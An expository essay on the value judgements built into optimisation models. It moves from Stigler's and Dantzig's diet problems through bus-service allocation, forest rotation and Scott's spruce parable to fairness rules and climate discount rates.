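# Modelling as an ethical act: what optimisation objectives leave out, and how to keep models from being followed uncritically

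## What is an optimisation model, and what does it leave out?

An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision. It lists the quantities the decision-maker can choose, gives a formula that scores each combination of choices, and sets out the conditions an acceptable combination must meet. A solver, now almost always a computer program, then searches for the combination with the best score. The discipline that grew up around these models is operations research, or operational research in Britain, where it began in the late 1930s as the country prepared for war with Germany. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) lists air traffic control, banking, defence, health, railways and retailing among the fields that had, by 2000, hired graduates from a single year of one master's course.

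Building such a model is a moral act in an everyday sense, because somebody decides which effects of a plan get a number, and the people who live with the plan usually haven't seen that decision. Any optimised plan therefore raises two questions: what did the modeller leave out, and who checks? One of the first problems solved this way, which was about food, shows why both matter.

### The parts of a model

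A model's decision variables are the quantities open to choice. The objective function, or objective, is the single quantity that the solver minimises or maximises. Constraints are the conditions that every permitted solution must meet, and the optimum is the permitted solution with the best value of the objective, which makes it the best only within the model. Ackoff and Sasieni (1968), in *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, add that the objective's value depends on some things that managers control and others that they do not, such as prices, and that the modeller has to supply numbers for both.

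When every unit of a quantity counts exactly as much as the unit before it, in the objective and in the constraints, the model is a linear program. Its general form is short:

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0

For example, in a model for choosing food, x is the list of amounts of each food and c is the list of prices, so c·x (each amount times its price, added up) is the total bill. A is a table with a row for each nutrient and a column for each food, and each entry is the amount of that nutrient in one unit of that food. Ax is therefore the total of each nutrient in the menu, and b is the list of minimum requirements. The condition x ≥ 0 rules out negative amounts of food. The problem is to find the cheapest shopping list that supplies at least the required amount of every nutrient.

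The NEOS Guide, an online introduction to optimisation, works through a version with three foods.

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A (units) | Calories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

A day's menu must supply between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A, with at most ten servings of any one food. (Upper limits fit the general form because "x is at most 10" is the same condition as "−x is at least −10".) The cheapest menu that meets these limits is 1.94 servings of corn, 10 of milk and 10 of bread, for $3.15.

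The solution also gives each constraint a shadow price, which is the amount the objective would change if the constraint moved by one unit. The calorie minimum has a shadow price of a quarter of a cent per calorie. The shadow price of the vitamin A minimum is zero, because the menu already contains 5,208 units and a slightly different minimum would change nothing. Allowing one more serving of bread would cut the menu's cost by about 11 cents, and one more serving of milk would cut it by about 7 cents.

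Modellers add those caps on servings to improve the quality of the menu, as the guide explains, and not to meet nutritional requirements. The ten-serving cap on bread is therefore a guess about how much bread a person will tolerate. Without the caps, the cheapest menu is ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread, with no corn, and it costs $2.91 a day, 24 cents less than with them.

### A year's food for $39.69

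The economist George Stigler worked on the full-sized problem during the Second World War and published the result in 1945. He had retail prices for 77 foods and a list of nine nutritional requirements from a 1943 report by the US National Research Council. He knew of no direct method for finding the minimum, so he worked by elimination, dropping foods that were inferior in every respect to some mixture of other foods. He arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices, but did not claim it was the cheapest possible.

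Stigler was open about the gaps. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes him as saying that the standards of adequacy had been established "perhaps prematurely and certainly very tentatively". His price list left out almost all fresh fruit, along with nuts and fresh fish. Even apples were a problem, because their vitamin C ranged from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 grams depending on the variety. Professional dieticians had drawn up low-cost diets that cost two or three times as much as his, because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Stigler deliberately excluded these considerations to separate the cost of physical need from the cost of custom, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

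Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig needed a test for the simplex method, his new general procedure for solving linear programs. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls asking a government nutritionist for data and says she became unfriendly once she understood what he wanted. He attributed her reaction to a footnote in Stigler's article that mocked publicly paid experts for recommending low-cost diets at twice the necessary price. In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards ran the test on Stigler's problem, which had nine equations in 77 unknowns. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators took about 120 man-days to reach the optimum of $39.69.

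Stigler's guess missed the exact minimum cost by 24 cents, or 0.6 per cent. He had deliberately left out taste, variety and custom. If the dieticians' menus cost two or three times as much as his diet, these were worth between $40 and $80 a year. Choosing what to model therefore changed the answer at least a hundred times as much as solving the model exactly instead of making a good guess.

Such choices can affect public policy. In the 1960s Mollie Orshansky proposed a US poverty line equal to three times the cost of a low-cost adequate diet, because the average family then spent a third of its income on food. Under that formula, each dollar that a more palatable diet adds to the food bill raises the poverty line by three dollars.

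### Dantzig's own dinner

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to plan his meals with a linear program. The decision variables were the amounts of more than 500 foods. The constraints were the nutritional requirements and a ceiling of 1,500 calories a day. Saving money did not interest him, and the trouble with diets is hunger, so his objective was to maximise the feeling of being full.

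Food tables don't list how filling each food is, so Dantzig used the food's weight minus the weight of the water in it. This was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal that people care about. People also use proxies to make far more important decisions than what to eat. Dantzig told his wife, Anne, that from that evening she should feed him whatever RAND's IBM 701 computer printed out.

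Anne thought the first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data table wrongly listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the model counted every ounce as solid food. The table must also have given vinegar no more than three calories a gallon, since 500 gallons fit under the 1,500-calorie limit. Dantzig noticed the problem himself, traced it to the table, and removed vinegar from the list of foods.

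The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes, because the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt. Dantzig dissolved four cubes in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he rang his doctor to ask why the requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day but left salt itself without a limit. By his account, the cap on cubes is how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming.

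On the third day the computer printed two pounds of bran. Anne objected this time, doubting that he would make it to the hospital. This was arguably another missing limit, and she imposed one of a couple of cupfuls of finely milled bran a day, but the deeper fault was the proxy. Bran scored very well because it is nearly all dry matter, and in a linear objective the second pound scores as much as the first, even though it adds less to the feeling of fullness.

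With bran capped, the next menu was almost the same, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which apparently had similar nutritional content, replaced the bran. The cap limited one food but didn't change the scoring rule that had ranked it highly, so another food with the same advantages replaced it. Anne had had enough by then. She said the menus contained some good ideas, but she put her husband on a diet she had devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

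Dantzig told this story for laughs some forty years later, so the quantities should not be taken too literally. Blackstrap molasses is about half sugar, so two pounds of it contain some 1,800 calories, already over his calorie limit. But even if he misremembered the amounts, a linear program does keep adding whatever scores best until a constraint stops it. In the three-food example, too, milk and bread are both exactly at their caps.

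### Two gaps

These dinners went wrong in two ways. The model suggested vinegar and 200 bouillon cubes because it misdescribed the world. Vinegar is mostly water, and that many bouillon cubes would make a person ill. Better data and more constraints reduce errors like these. The model suggested bran and molasses because its objective didn't match its purpose. Dantzig wanted to lose weight without being miserable, but he was maximising pounds of dry matter, so he would have got the bran, and then the molasses, even with a flawless food table.

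Either gap can produce a strange menu, so it is hard to tell from the menu which one is responsible. The natural response is to forbid the strange item. That was a sound fix for the bouillon, but for the bran it only moved the problem to the next food on the list. The errors were also easy to notice because they were enormous. Anyone would reject 500 gallons of vinegar without training, but a menu with 50% more salt than is healthy would probably have been served without question.

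Omissions can also reverse the ranking of plans. Analysts who compare plans on several objectives usually keep only the "noninferior" ones, meaning those for which no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, a paper in *Management Science*, points out that when the formulation misses important elements, the best plan may be among those discarded. Stigler's diet is a small example. He observed that a slightly higher cost would buy much more variety. Most people would choose the more varied diet, but it is inferior in a model that counts only cost and nutrients.

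### Why omission is not a fault in itself

A model does not have to include everything to be useful. The management blog Future of CIO (2013) quotes the statistician George Box as saying "All models are wrong, some models are useful". In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum give the example of a beginner's programming exercise, in which a student writes a "bank account" program by defining a few variables and functions, without having to build a bank. The program works because it leaves so much out. Laufer and colleagues add that leaving things out also risks losing information that matters.

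Which omissions matter depends on what the model is used for. *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) uses the standard example of a subway map. Riders do not need the map to show distances or curves accurately, but a map that drew two nearby stations as one dot would badly mislead them, because they would try to change trains there. The book also describes a simple climate model that treats the Earth as a featureless ball in sunlight. It puts the planet's temperature at about −18°C, when the true average is around 15°C. The model is useless for forecasting but very good for explaining why the Earth settles at a steady temperature at all, which happens because outgoing energy comes to balance incoming energy.

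Modellers may be more prone to put too much into a model than to leave too much out. *Model Accuracy*, a section of an operations research textbook, says that critics too often fault a model for missing some operational detail, which pushes people who build simulations to include too much. The textbook's test is how well the model helps with the decision. An elaborate simulation is unnecessary if a simple formula for waiting lines is enough to choose a staff rota, and in the textbook's example of an emergency-call service, the results were due within a month.

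Ackoff and Sasieni point out that an optimum is the best solution to the problem as the model describes it. It would be the best solution to the real problem only if the description were perfect, and no description is. They were still optimistic, reasoning that a good model yields a good approximation and that the result is in any case considerably better than the procedure it replaces. That last claim is too strong, since the vinegar menu was no improvement on Dantzig's existing diet. Their advice to check the model against reality, and to compare its predicted results with those of existing practice before changing anything, is sounder.

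Russell Ackoff later lost much of this confidence. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), he argued that the field's whole concept of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity were deficient. Two decades later, Pidd agreed that ill-defined strategic problems, with many parties and conflicting aims, needed a different approach. But he thought Ackoff was probably wrong to expect highly mathematical models to have little strategic role, since dynamic pricing relied on large optimisation models.

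The philosopher Wendy Parker proposes that a model should be adequate for its purpose, meaning good enough for a stated use, rather than perfect. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) defines two strengths of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it there achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose, and anyone who relies on a model repeatedly needs to know whether it meets this second standard. In both cases the model has to suit the combination of the part of the world it represents, the person using it, the method of use, the surrounding circumstances and the goal. Very accurate equations can fail as an explanation because they are too complex for the user to understand. A model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta had to be reasonably accurate, but also fast enough to try out many policies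 within a five-year programme. Its builders also valued it for being transparent enough to explore with the people affected.

A model can therefore be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), an abstract for a conference talk, describes climate scientists who excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables. The same is true of the diet models. Stigler's worked well for testing the simplex method and for measuring how little bare nutrition costs, but it would have been a bad way to plan meals for a canteen. Dantzig's failed when he meant to eat whatever it prescribed, but the same equations did rather well once Anne read the menus for ideas and made the decision herself.

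Parker considers several objections. One is that the standard demands too much, because evaluators often can't tell whether a model meets it. She replies that sometimes they can't, and that they can then choose an easier purpose, such as showing what might happen instead of predicting what will. Another is that the standard treats accuracy as one convenience among others. She agrees that many purposes require a highly accurate model, but a model that is too slow or too opaque for its users can fail those purposes just as an inaccurate one can.

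Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case in microbiome research to argue that the standard can stop being a good tool when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. The diet story fits this objection closely. Whoever recorded vinegar as a waterless acid presumably did not expect the figure to be used to maximise dry weight, and the experts who set no limit on salt were writing for readers with ordinary sense. Both tables may have been adequate for the people who made them, but nobody had checked them for Dantzig's intended use.

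He did the checking himself, with help from his doctor and his wife, and it was quick because he would be eating the food himself that same evening. His colleague Ray Fulkerson had thought the experiment crazy, because one solves models "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Models are usually solved for others, and then the person who experiences a bad solution is seldom the person who can add the missing constraint. Pidd describes how that person's complaint can get lost. Analysts who believe that a fully rational analysis must yield the correct decision come to see putting it into practice as explaining it to people who do not yet understand, and anyone who still disagrees looks irrational.

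## Where do value judgements enter an optimisation model?

Someone may accept every figure in an optimised plan and still have a good objection to it, because building the model required judgements about what matters, how much and for whom. Data alone cannot settle these value judgements. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer and colleagues follow a model from the choice of variables to the moment someone acts on the answer, and describe six problems that people tend to neglect. Modellers leave values out or put them in the wrong part of the model. They treat connected decisions as separate. They write the model for one decision-maker when several people with different goals have a stake. They measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing badly. They take shortcuts when solving the model without reporting how much accuracy they gave up. Finally, people treat the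 word "optimal" as if it justified the decision.

A hypothetical bus operator illustrates most of these. It has 100 vehicle-hours a day to divide between the suburbs, where an hour of service earns £50, and a poor district, where an hour earns £20.

### What is open to choice

The modeller makes the first value judgement before writing an objective, by choosing which quantities are decision variables. The operator's model has two, the hours for each area. Fares and fleet size are fixed in the model, although people set them and could change them. The solver therefore cannot find that a cheaper fare would fill the buses in the poor district, or that ten more vehicle-hours would cover their own cost.

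Choosing a decision variable also means taking a position on who gets to decide. Laufer and colleagues point to staff-planning models that treat employees' time as something the employer can allocate freely. A union might want to negotiate how that time is allocated, but anyone who uses such a model has already assumed that the employer decides.

Modellers can also draw the boundary around a decision in the wrong place. A transport authority might first choose how many motorway lanes to reserve for shared cars and then set the toll. But the toll changes how many people drive, which changes how useful the reserved lanes are, so two choices that are each optimal alone can work poorly together. The same problem arises when decisions are repeated. PredPol, a commercial program, used past crime data to recommend where American police should patrol. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol,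 each recommendation affects the data used for the next one, and patrols can become concentrated in the same neighbourhoods.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that the constraints usually affect the outcome more than any optimisation within them. They support this with examples, such as doctors, whose practice depends more on regulation and the state of medicine than on their own decisions. The examples do little to show that this is usually true, but they are a good reason to question the numbers a model treats as fixed before accepting its optimum.

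### A minimum or a goal

The objective depends on who chooses it. Laufer and colleagues imagine a board of directors deciding what to do with the year's earnings. The board may put dividends first, but it may spend more on pay if it includes union members. People with no say in the objective, such as those living downstream of a factory, may not know that anything is being optimised.

People who agree on which values matter still have to decide where to put them in the model. Suppose the bus operator is a private company that maximises profit. Without any other requirement, it would run all 100 hours in the suburbs and earn £5,000. The council's contract requires at least 20 hours in the poor district, so the most profitable plan is 80 hours in the suburbs and 20 in the poor district, which earns £4,400.

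Now suppose a public agency runs the same buses and maximises hours in the poor district while keeping profit at or above £3,000. Each hour moved there from the suburbs reduces profit by £30, and the agency can give up £2,000, so it can move about 67 hours. Both models include the same two values, access and money, but the second gives the poor district more than three times as much service.

A constraint has no influence on the choice among plans that meet it. The company would not have run even the first hour without the requirement, and the requirement gives it no reason to run a 21st, so it stops exactly at the minimum. Laufer and colleagues expect a property developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats to do the same. Optimisation, by contrast, improves the objective as far as the constraints allow. Laufer and colleagues observe that if safety were a carmaker's only objective,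 the best car would be one that stayed parked.

The council could get the agency's plan from the company by writing 67 hours into the contract, but the two models would still respond differently to a change in suburban earnings.

| A suburban hour earns | Maximise profit, at least 20 hours for the poor district | Maximise hours for the poor district, at least £3,000 profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £60 | 20 hours, £5,200 | 75 hours, £3,000 |
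| £50 | 20 hours, £4,400 | 67 hours, £3,000 |
| £30 | 20 hours, £2,800 | 0 hours, £3,000 |

If access is a constraint, the district's service never changes, and the company's owners take all the gains and losses. If access is the objective, the district takes them instead, and it loses all its buses in a bad enough year. Laufer and colleagues call constraints potentially weak as ethical interventions. That is true in good years, but in bad years the constraint protects the district better, and somebody who needs the bus to keep a job might well prefer it.

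### The price nobody set

The company's 20-hour minimum has a shadow price of £30 an hour, because if the council raised the minimum to 21, the company would move one hour from the suburbs, lose £50 and gain £20. The £30 follows from the fares, whether or not anyone calculates it, although nobody entered it into the model as the worth of a bus service.

A shadow price measures what a value costs. It shows what people think the value is worth only if they knew the cost when they chose. If the council knew and still stopped at 20 hours, it presumably judged the 21st hour to be worth less than £30, or £2 a passenger with 15 passengers an hour. If the council picked 20 because it is a round number, the £30 doesn't reflect its opinions, but it gives the councillors a definite figure to judge. They can also compare it with other shadow prices. If a minimum on a hospital route had a shadow price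 of £90, the company would be giving up three times as much for the last hour there as for the last hour in the poor district, and somebody ought to be able to explain why.

Replacing the minimum with a direct price on access works badly in this model, though it might seem more honest. Suppose the modeller maximises profit plus a fixed amount for every hour of service in the poor district. If that amount is below £30, the district gets no buses, and if it is above £30, the district gets all 100 hours. No single price selects a plan in between, because the hundredth hour counts as much as the first, just as every pound of bran counted equally in Dantzig's model. To arrive at 20 hours, the modeller would have to specify how the value of an hour falls as service improves. Setting a minimum does this crudely and so also puts a price on access, since it treats each hour up to the twentieth as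 worth any amount of money and each later hour as worth only its fares.

### Measuring and solving

All these models measure service in vehicle-hours. An hour at eight in the morning, when people are going to work, counts the same as an hour at eleven at night, when the bus may be empty, so the company could meet its obligation by running buses when hardly anyone wants them. Laufer and colleagues note that a transit model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Such a model leaves out whether a wheelchair fits. Errors in the data are a separate problem, because an optimiser tends to favour options that are overrated in the data.

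Modellers simplify the problem further so that a computer can solve it. One way is to use a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every plan the original allowed and usually some others. Its best score is therefore at least as good as the true best, but the plan that achieves it may be impossible. The agency's "about 67 hours" is an example. The exact answer is 66⅔ hours, and rounding up to 67 would reduce the profit to £2,990, below the required £3,000. If the district's service has to come in eight-hour shifts, the most it can have is 64 hours.

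The other kind is an approximation, where the solver stops once its plan is guaranteed to be within some margin of the best. Laufer and colleagues want modellers to report that margin. It would also help to report what varies among the plans within it. With a 5 per cent margin, the solver could return any plan that earns the company at least £4,180, and such plans can give the poor district anything from 20 to 27 hours. The owners would hardly notice the difference, but the district could get over a third more service.

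### When to fell a forest

A model can leave out a value entirely. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that switches to a cheaper textile factory with dangerous working conditions. The modeller may have carelessly failed to learn about the conditions or deliberately left them out, but the model looks the same either way. In forestry, economists later added a missing value to a famous model, so anyone can calculate the effect of leaving it out.

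In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann worked out how to value timber land. An owner who waits another year before felling gets more wood, but also delays the next crop and every crop after that. Suppose a stand felled at age T brings in R(T) and the interest rate is r. Ignoring planting costs, the income from felling every T years for ever is worth, today,

V(T) = R(T) / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

and the best felling age is the T that makes V largest. Snyder and Bhattacharyya (1985), in *Costs, Benefits and the Optimal Rotation of Standing Forests*, call this a timber management problem that abstracts from the other uses of forest land. *Optimal Stand Management*, a US Forest Service paper, likewise lists a single management objective among the assumptions that later versions relaxed.

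Hartman (1976), in *The harvesting decision when a standing forest has value*, added the benefits that a forest provides before anyone cuts it down. If H(T) is the sum of those benefits up to age T, with interest, the formula becomes

V(T) = (R(T) + H(T)) / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

In an invented example, a hectare of land is newly planted and the interest rate is 3 per cent. Choosing that rate is itself a judgement about how much the future counts. The timber is worth £8,000 at age 40, £18,000 at 60 and £28,000 at 80. From age 40 the standing trees also benefit walkers and wildlife each year.

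| Plan | Timber only | Standing forest worth £400 a year | Standing forest worth £1,500 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fell at 40 | £3,537 | £3,537 | £3,537 |
| Fell at 60 | £3,680 | £5,877 | £11,920 |
| Fell at 80 | £2,904 | £6,033 | £14,636 |
| Never fell | £0 | £4,087 | £15,328 |

If the model counts only timber, the owner should fell the trees at 60 years. If it also values the standing trees at £400 a year, the best age is 80, and at £1,500 a year the owner should never fell them. *On the Optimal Forest Harvesting Decision* (Strang, 1983) found that never felling is optimal more often, and for more reasons, than earlier work had suggested.

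Leaving out walkers and wildlife has the same effect on the felling age as pricing them at zero, whether or not Faustmann believed they were worthless. Including them doesn't require an exact price, because felling at 80 is better than felling at 60 if the standing forest is worth more than about £333 a year. People who can't agree on a figure might still agree on whether it is above £333. Omitting a benefit that the land gives every year, whatever the age of the trees, is harmless because it would add the same amount to every plan and not change their ranking.

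### Scott's parable of the spruce

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott writes, admitting to slight exaggeration, that early modern European states saw their forests as little more than a single number, the yearly revenue from timber. That number omitted leaves for fodder, fruit for people and animals, bark for medicine and tanning, and nearly all the ways villagers used the woods.

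From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony set out to estimate a forest's yield more exactly. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and the nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, contained. With tables built on these figures, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest.

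Foresters then began to make forests that resembled the tables. They cleared the underbrush, planted in straight rows and cut the number of species, often to one. Peasants lost their grazing, food, materials and medicines, but the first crop of Norway spruce was so profitable that few wanted to go back to mixed woodland. Problems with the trees appeared only after the second planting, about a century after the change began. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 per cent of its production over two or three generations, and explains that the first crop had apparently been living off soil that the older forest had built up.

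These are two different failures, much like those of Dantzig's dinners. The peasants lost out because the objective left out their uses of the forest. The second crop suffered, if Scott is right, because the foresters misunderstood how soil works, and that reduced the revenue they were trying to maximise.

Scott calls the story a parable, and other research supports some parts of it better than others. The decline in growth has the weakest support. According to *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), signs of decline appeared in Germany in the 1920s, but later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. By about 2000, European forests were generally growing faster than they had 50 years before. This doesn't prove that pure spruce left the soil unharmed, because carbon dioxide, nitrogen in the rain and better planting stock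 help explain the faster growth. FAO also credits the end of litter raking, villagers' practice of gathering fallen leaves and needles for animal bedding, so at least one customary use of the forest was bad for the trees.

Evidence from South Australia suggests that management matters a great deal. Second crops of pine there grew about 30 per cent less than the first, and researchers mainly blamed weeds and burning, which destroyed organic matter. Once growers fixed those problems and planted better stock, later crops, which were still pine plantations, outgrew the first.

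Scott also writes that the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases of this decline. Goethe-Institut's *The History of the German Forest* connects the word with the 1980s, when forest dieback became an issue in the 1983 election and most people blamed it on air pollution.

People had already altered Europe's forests long before scientific forestry. *Forest History*, a 2021 review, describes people clearing woodland in prosperous times and trees partly returning in hard ones. Scott himself says that felling had badly degraded many of the old forests. Farmer (2013), reviewing Joachim Radkau's *Wood*, reports Radkau's view that the "forest famine" used to justify state control was more an institutional crisis than an ecological one. The older system had user rights and wood courts. This weakens the foresters' case for taking over and strengthens Scott's point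 about what the peasants lost.

The foresters' own writings may not be fully reliable. Forestry science belonged to cameralism, the German study of state finance and administration. In *The Disordered Police State*, the historian Andre Wakefield argues that cameralists wrote partly to win patronage for themselves and good publicity for their princes. On the book site Rorotoko, Wakefield adds that historians have mostly taken these texts at face value. The forests may therefore have been less orderly than the texts suggest. Scott acknowledges some of this, noting that villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood.

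In *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, Hölzl and Oosthoek point out that no central authority ran Germany's forests except under the Nazis and in East Germany, though this is less of a problem for Scott's claims about individual states such as Prussia. They also say that forest cover in the German states recovered early, and that such recoveries often coincided with the rise of state forestry, which counts in its favour.

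Scott's warning that a forest of one species is fragile has held up better. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that German spruce stocks fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022 as the climate changed, while pine stocks grew. An owner with both would have been better protected than one with only spruce. The villagers, however, would have lost their grazing even if every crop of spruce had grown better than the last. Overall, the German case is good evidence about who is harmed by an omission, but weaker evidence that pursuing a narrow objective undermines that objective.

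### What "optimal" can justify

A Saxon forester could truthfully have called rows of spruce optimal for timber revenue over one rotation. Calling them simply "optimal" would sound like a much bigger claim. Laufer and colleagues object to phrases such as "an optimal economic policy" because such phrases name no objective that anyone could examine.

Naming the objective doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can choose it to fit a decision they have already made. Suppose the bus company's manager has privately promised the poor district 35 hours. The manager sets the minimum at 35, runs the model, and reports that a split of 65 and 35 hours is optimal, with a profit of £3,950. The manager could make any other split of the 100 hours optimal in the same way. Kloumann and Tygert describe the extreme case, an objective that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else,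 but add that nobody could usefully optimise it because they would have to know the answer first. A minimum of 35 hours looks ordinary, though, and a reader of the report cannot tell whether the manager set it before or after deciding on the split.

Calling a plan "optimal" still rules out some alternatives, for instance running 75 hours in the suburbs and 20 in the poor district, which would needlessly leave five vehicle-hours idle. But anyone who rejects the aims has no reason to accept the plan, however good the mathematics.

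Defenders of modelling can fairly reply that people who decide without a model make the same judgements but leave no record of them. A manager who gives the poor district 20 hours by instinct also gives up £30 for the last hour, but nobody can see the figure or argue with it. In *Using Values in Operations Research* (1994), Ralph Keeney begins by observing that values pervade the field as objectives, goals, criteria and performance measures. Keeney therefore wants analysts to identify, structure and quantify them deliberately, and to use them to create better alternatives as well as to rank existing ones.

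For the buses, that would mean asking what the vehicle-hours are for. If they are for getting people to work and to the clinic, a minibus that passengers can book might do that for less than a large bus on a timetable. Neither the company's model nor the agency's could have produced this option, because both were built to divide 100 vehicle-hours.

However, writing down an objective exposes only the judgements it includes. The foresters' tables were explicit about timber but omitted the use of leaves as cattle feed. Keeney's first step, identifying values before quantifying them, might have revealed this use if someone had asked the villagers.

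## How does an objective weigh one person, or one generation, against another?

Even if a modeller has asked everyone affected by a decision what matters to them, the objective is still a single number, so the modeller needs a rule for combining one person's gains with another's losses. In an invented example, three plans affect two people, Ana and Ben, and the figures measure how well off each person would be under each plan.

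| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Worse-off person's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

Plan A has the largest sum, plan B has the largest product, and plan C gives the worse-off person the most. Nobody disagrees about these facts, so the choice of plan depends entirely on the rule used to compare them.

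Each rule comes from a different ethical view. Adding up welfare is utilitarianism, associated with Jeremy Bentham, which counts only the total, regardless of who has it. Multiplying comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It ranks plans in the same order as adding up logarithms, so equal percentage gains count equally, and raising Ben from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising Ana from 10 to 20. Looking only at the worst-off person follows the philosopher John Rawls, though he meant this principle for a society's basic institutions and not for every decision made within them.

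The sum and the worst-off rule also work only if Ana's and Ben's welfare are measured on the same scale. If someone measured Ben's in units half as large, all his figures would double. Plan B would then have the largest sum (14, against 12 for A and 13.5 for C), and the worse-off person would also do best under it. The products would all double too, so their order would not change. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can observe how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, and many economists then stopped making such comparisons, but a modeller who adds up welfare has to make them.

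### The price of fairness

These rules are all special cases of one formula, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, use to help managers choose an objective. A plan is "alpha-fair" if it maximises

W = Σ u^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log u when α = 1

where u is each person's welfare and α, which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. A small gain for someone at level u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. At α = 0 everyone's gains count the same, which gives the sum. At α = 1, which gives the product, a small gain for Ben at 1 counts ten times as much as the same gain for Ana at 10, and at α = 2 it counts a hundred times as much. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

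For Ana and Ben, plan A is best if α is below about 0.23, plan C if α is above about 5.7, and plan B if α is in between. People with very different views about inequality could therefore agree on plan B without agreeing on a value of α.

In 2011 the same researchers defined the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total that a fairer plan gives up. Plan B's price is 1 out of 11, or 9 per cent, and plan C's is 18 per cent. The price can rise steeply with the number of parties. If each party would reach the same maximum when given everything it wanted, the formula in Bertsimas and colleagues gives a ceiling at α = 1 of 9 per cent for two parties and 60 per cent for twenty. Under the worst-off rule the ceilings are 11 and 82 per cent. Real cases can come close to these ceilings, for example in a computer network where some users' traffic ties up many links at once.

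The phrase "price of fairness" treats the largest total as the natural starting point, but Bertsimas and colleagues also measure the opposite loss, the "price of efficiency". This is the percentage by which the worst-off party's share falls below the most it could have been guaranteed. For plan A it is 78 per cent, because Ben gets 1 when he could have had 4.5.

Maximising the sum is hard to fault when Ana can pay Ben. She can take plan A and give him 4.5, leaving each of them with 5.5, which is more than either gets under plan C. Many cost-benefit analysts go further and approve a plan if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The economist Amartya Sen called such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if Ana pays, because both are then better off, and unconvincing if she doesn't, because Ben still has only 1.

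Often no such payment is possible. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of donated organs, where the obvious objective is to maximise the years of healthy life that transplants add. That objective may exclude patients of a certain age or physiology, and money is poor compensation for not getting a kidney. In American air traffic control, the obvious objective is to minimise the total cost of delays, but officials reallocating landing slots in bad weather concentrated on dividing them in a way the airlines would regard as fair, and ignored delays.

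### Discounting the future

People who live at different times also need a rule. Economists usually divide a cost or benefit that is t years away by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. The standard formula for r comes from the work of the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

The first term, ρ, is the rate of pure time preference. It reduces the weight on people's welfare merely because they live later, so if ρ = 0, equally well-off people count equally whenever they live. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The elasticity η plays the same role as α, measuring how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century than today. An extra pound will then count for about a seventh as much if η = 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η = 2.

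The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, used ρ = 0.1 per cent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Soon afterwards, the economist William Nordhaus used ρ = 1.5 per cent, η = 2 and g = 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. A loss of $1,000 billion in 100 years counts as about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and about $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's. A programme that cost $100 billion now and prevented the whole loss would therefore be well worth the money at Stern's rate but a very poor investment at Nordhaus's.

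Much of the ethical argument has been about ρ, but ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from ηg, which combines a value judgement (η) with a forecast (g). If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's ρ and changed nothing else, the loss would still have been valued at only $18 billion.

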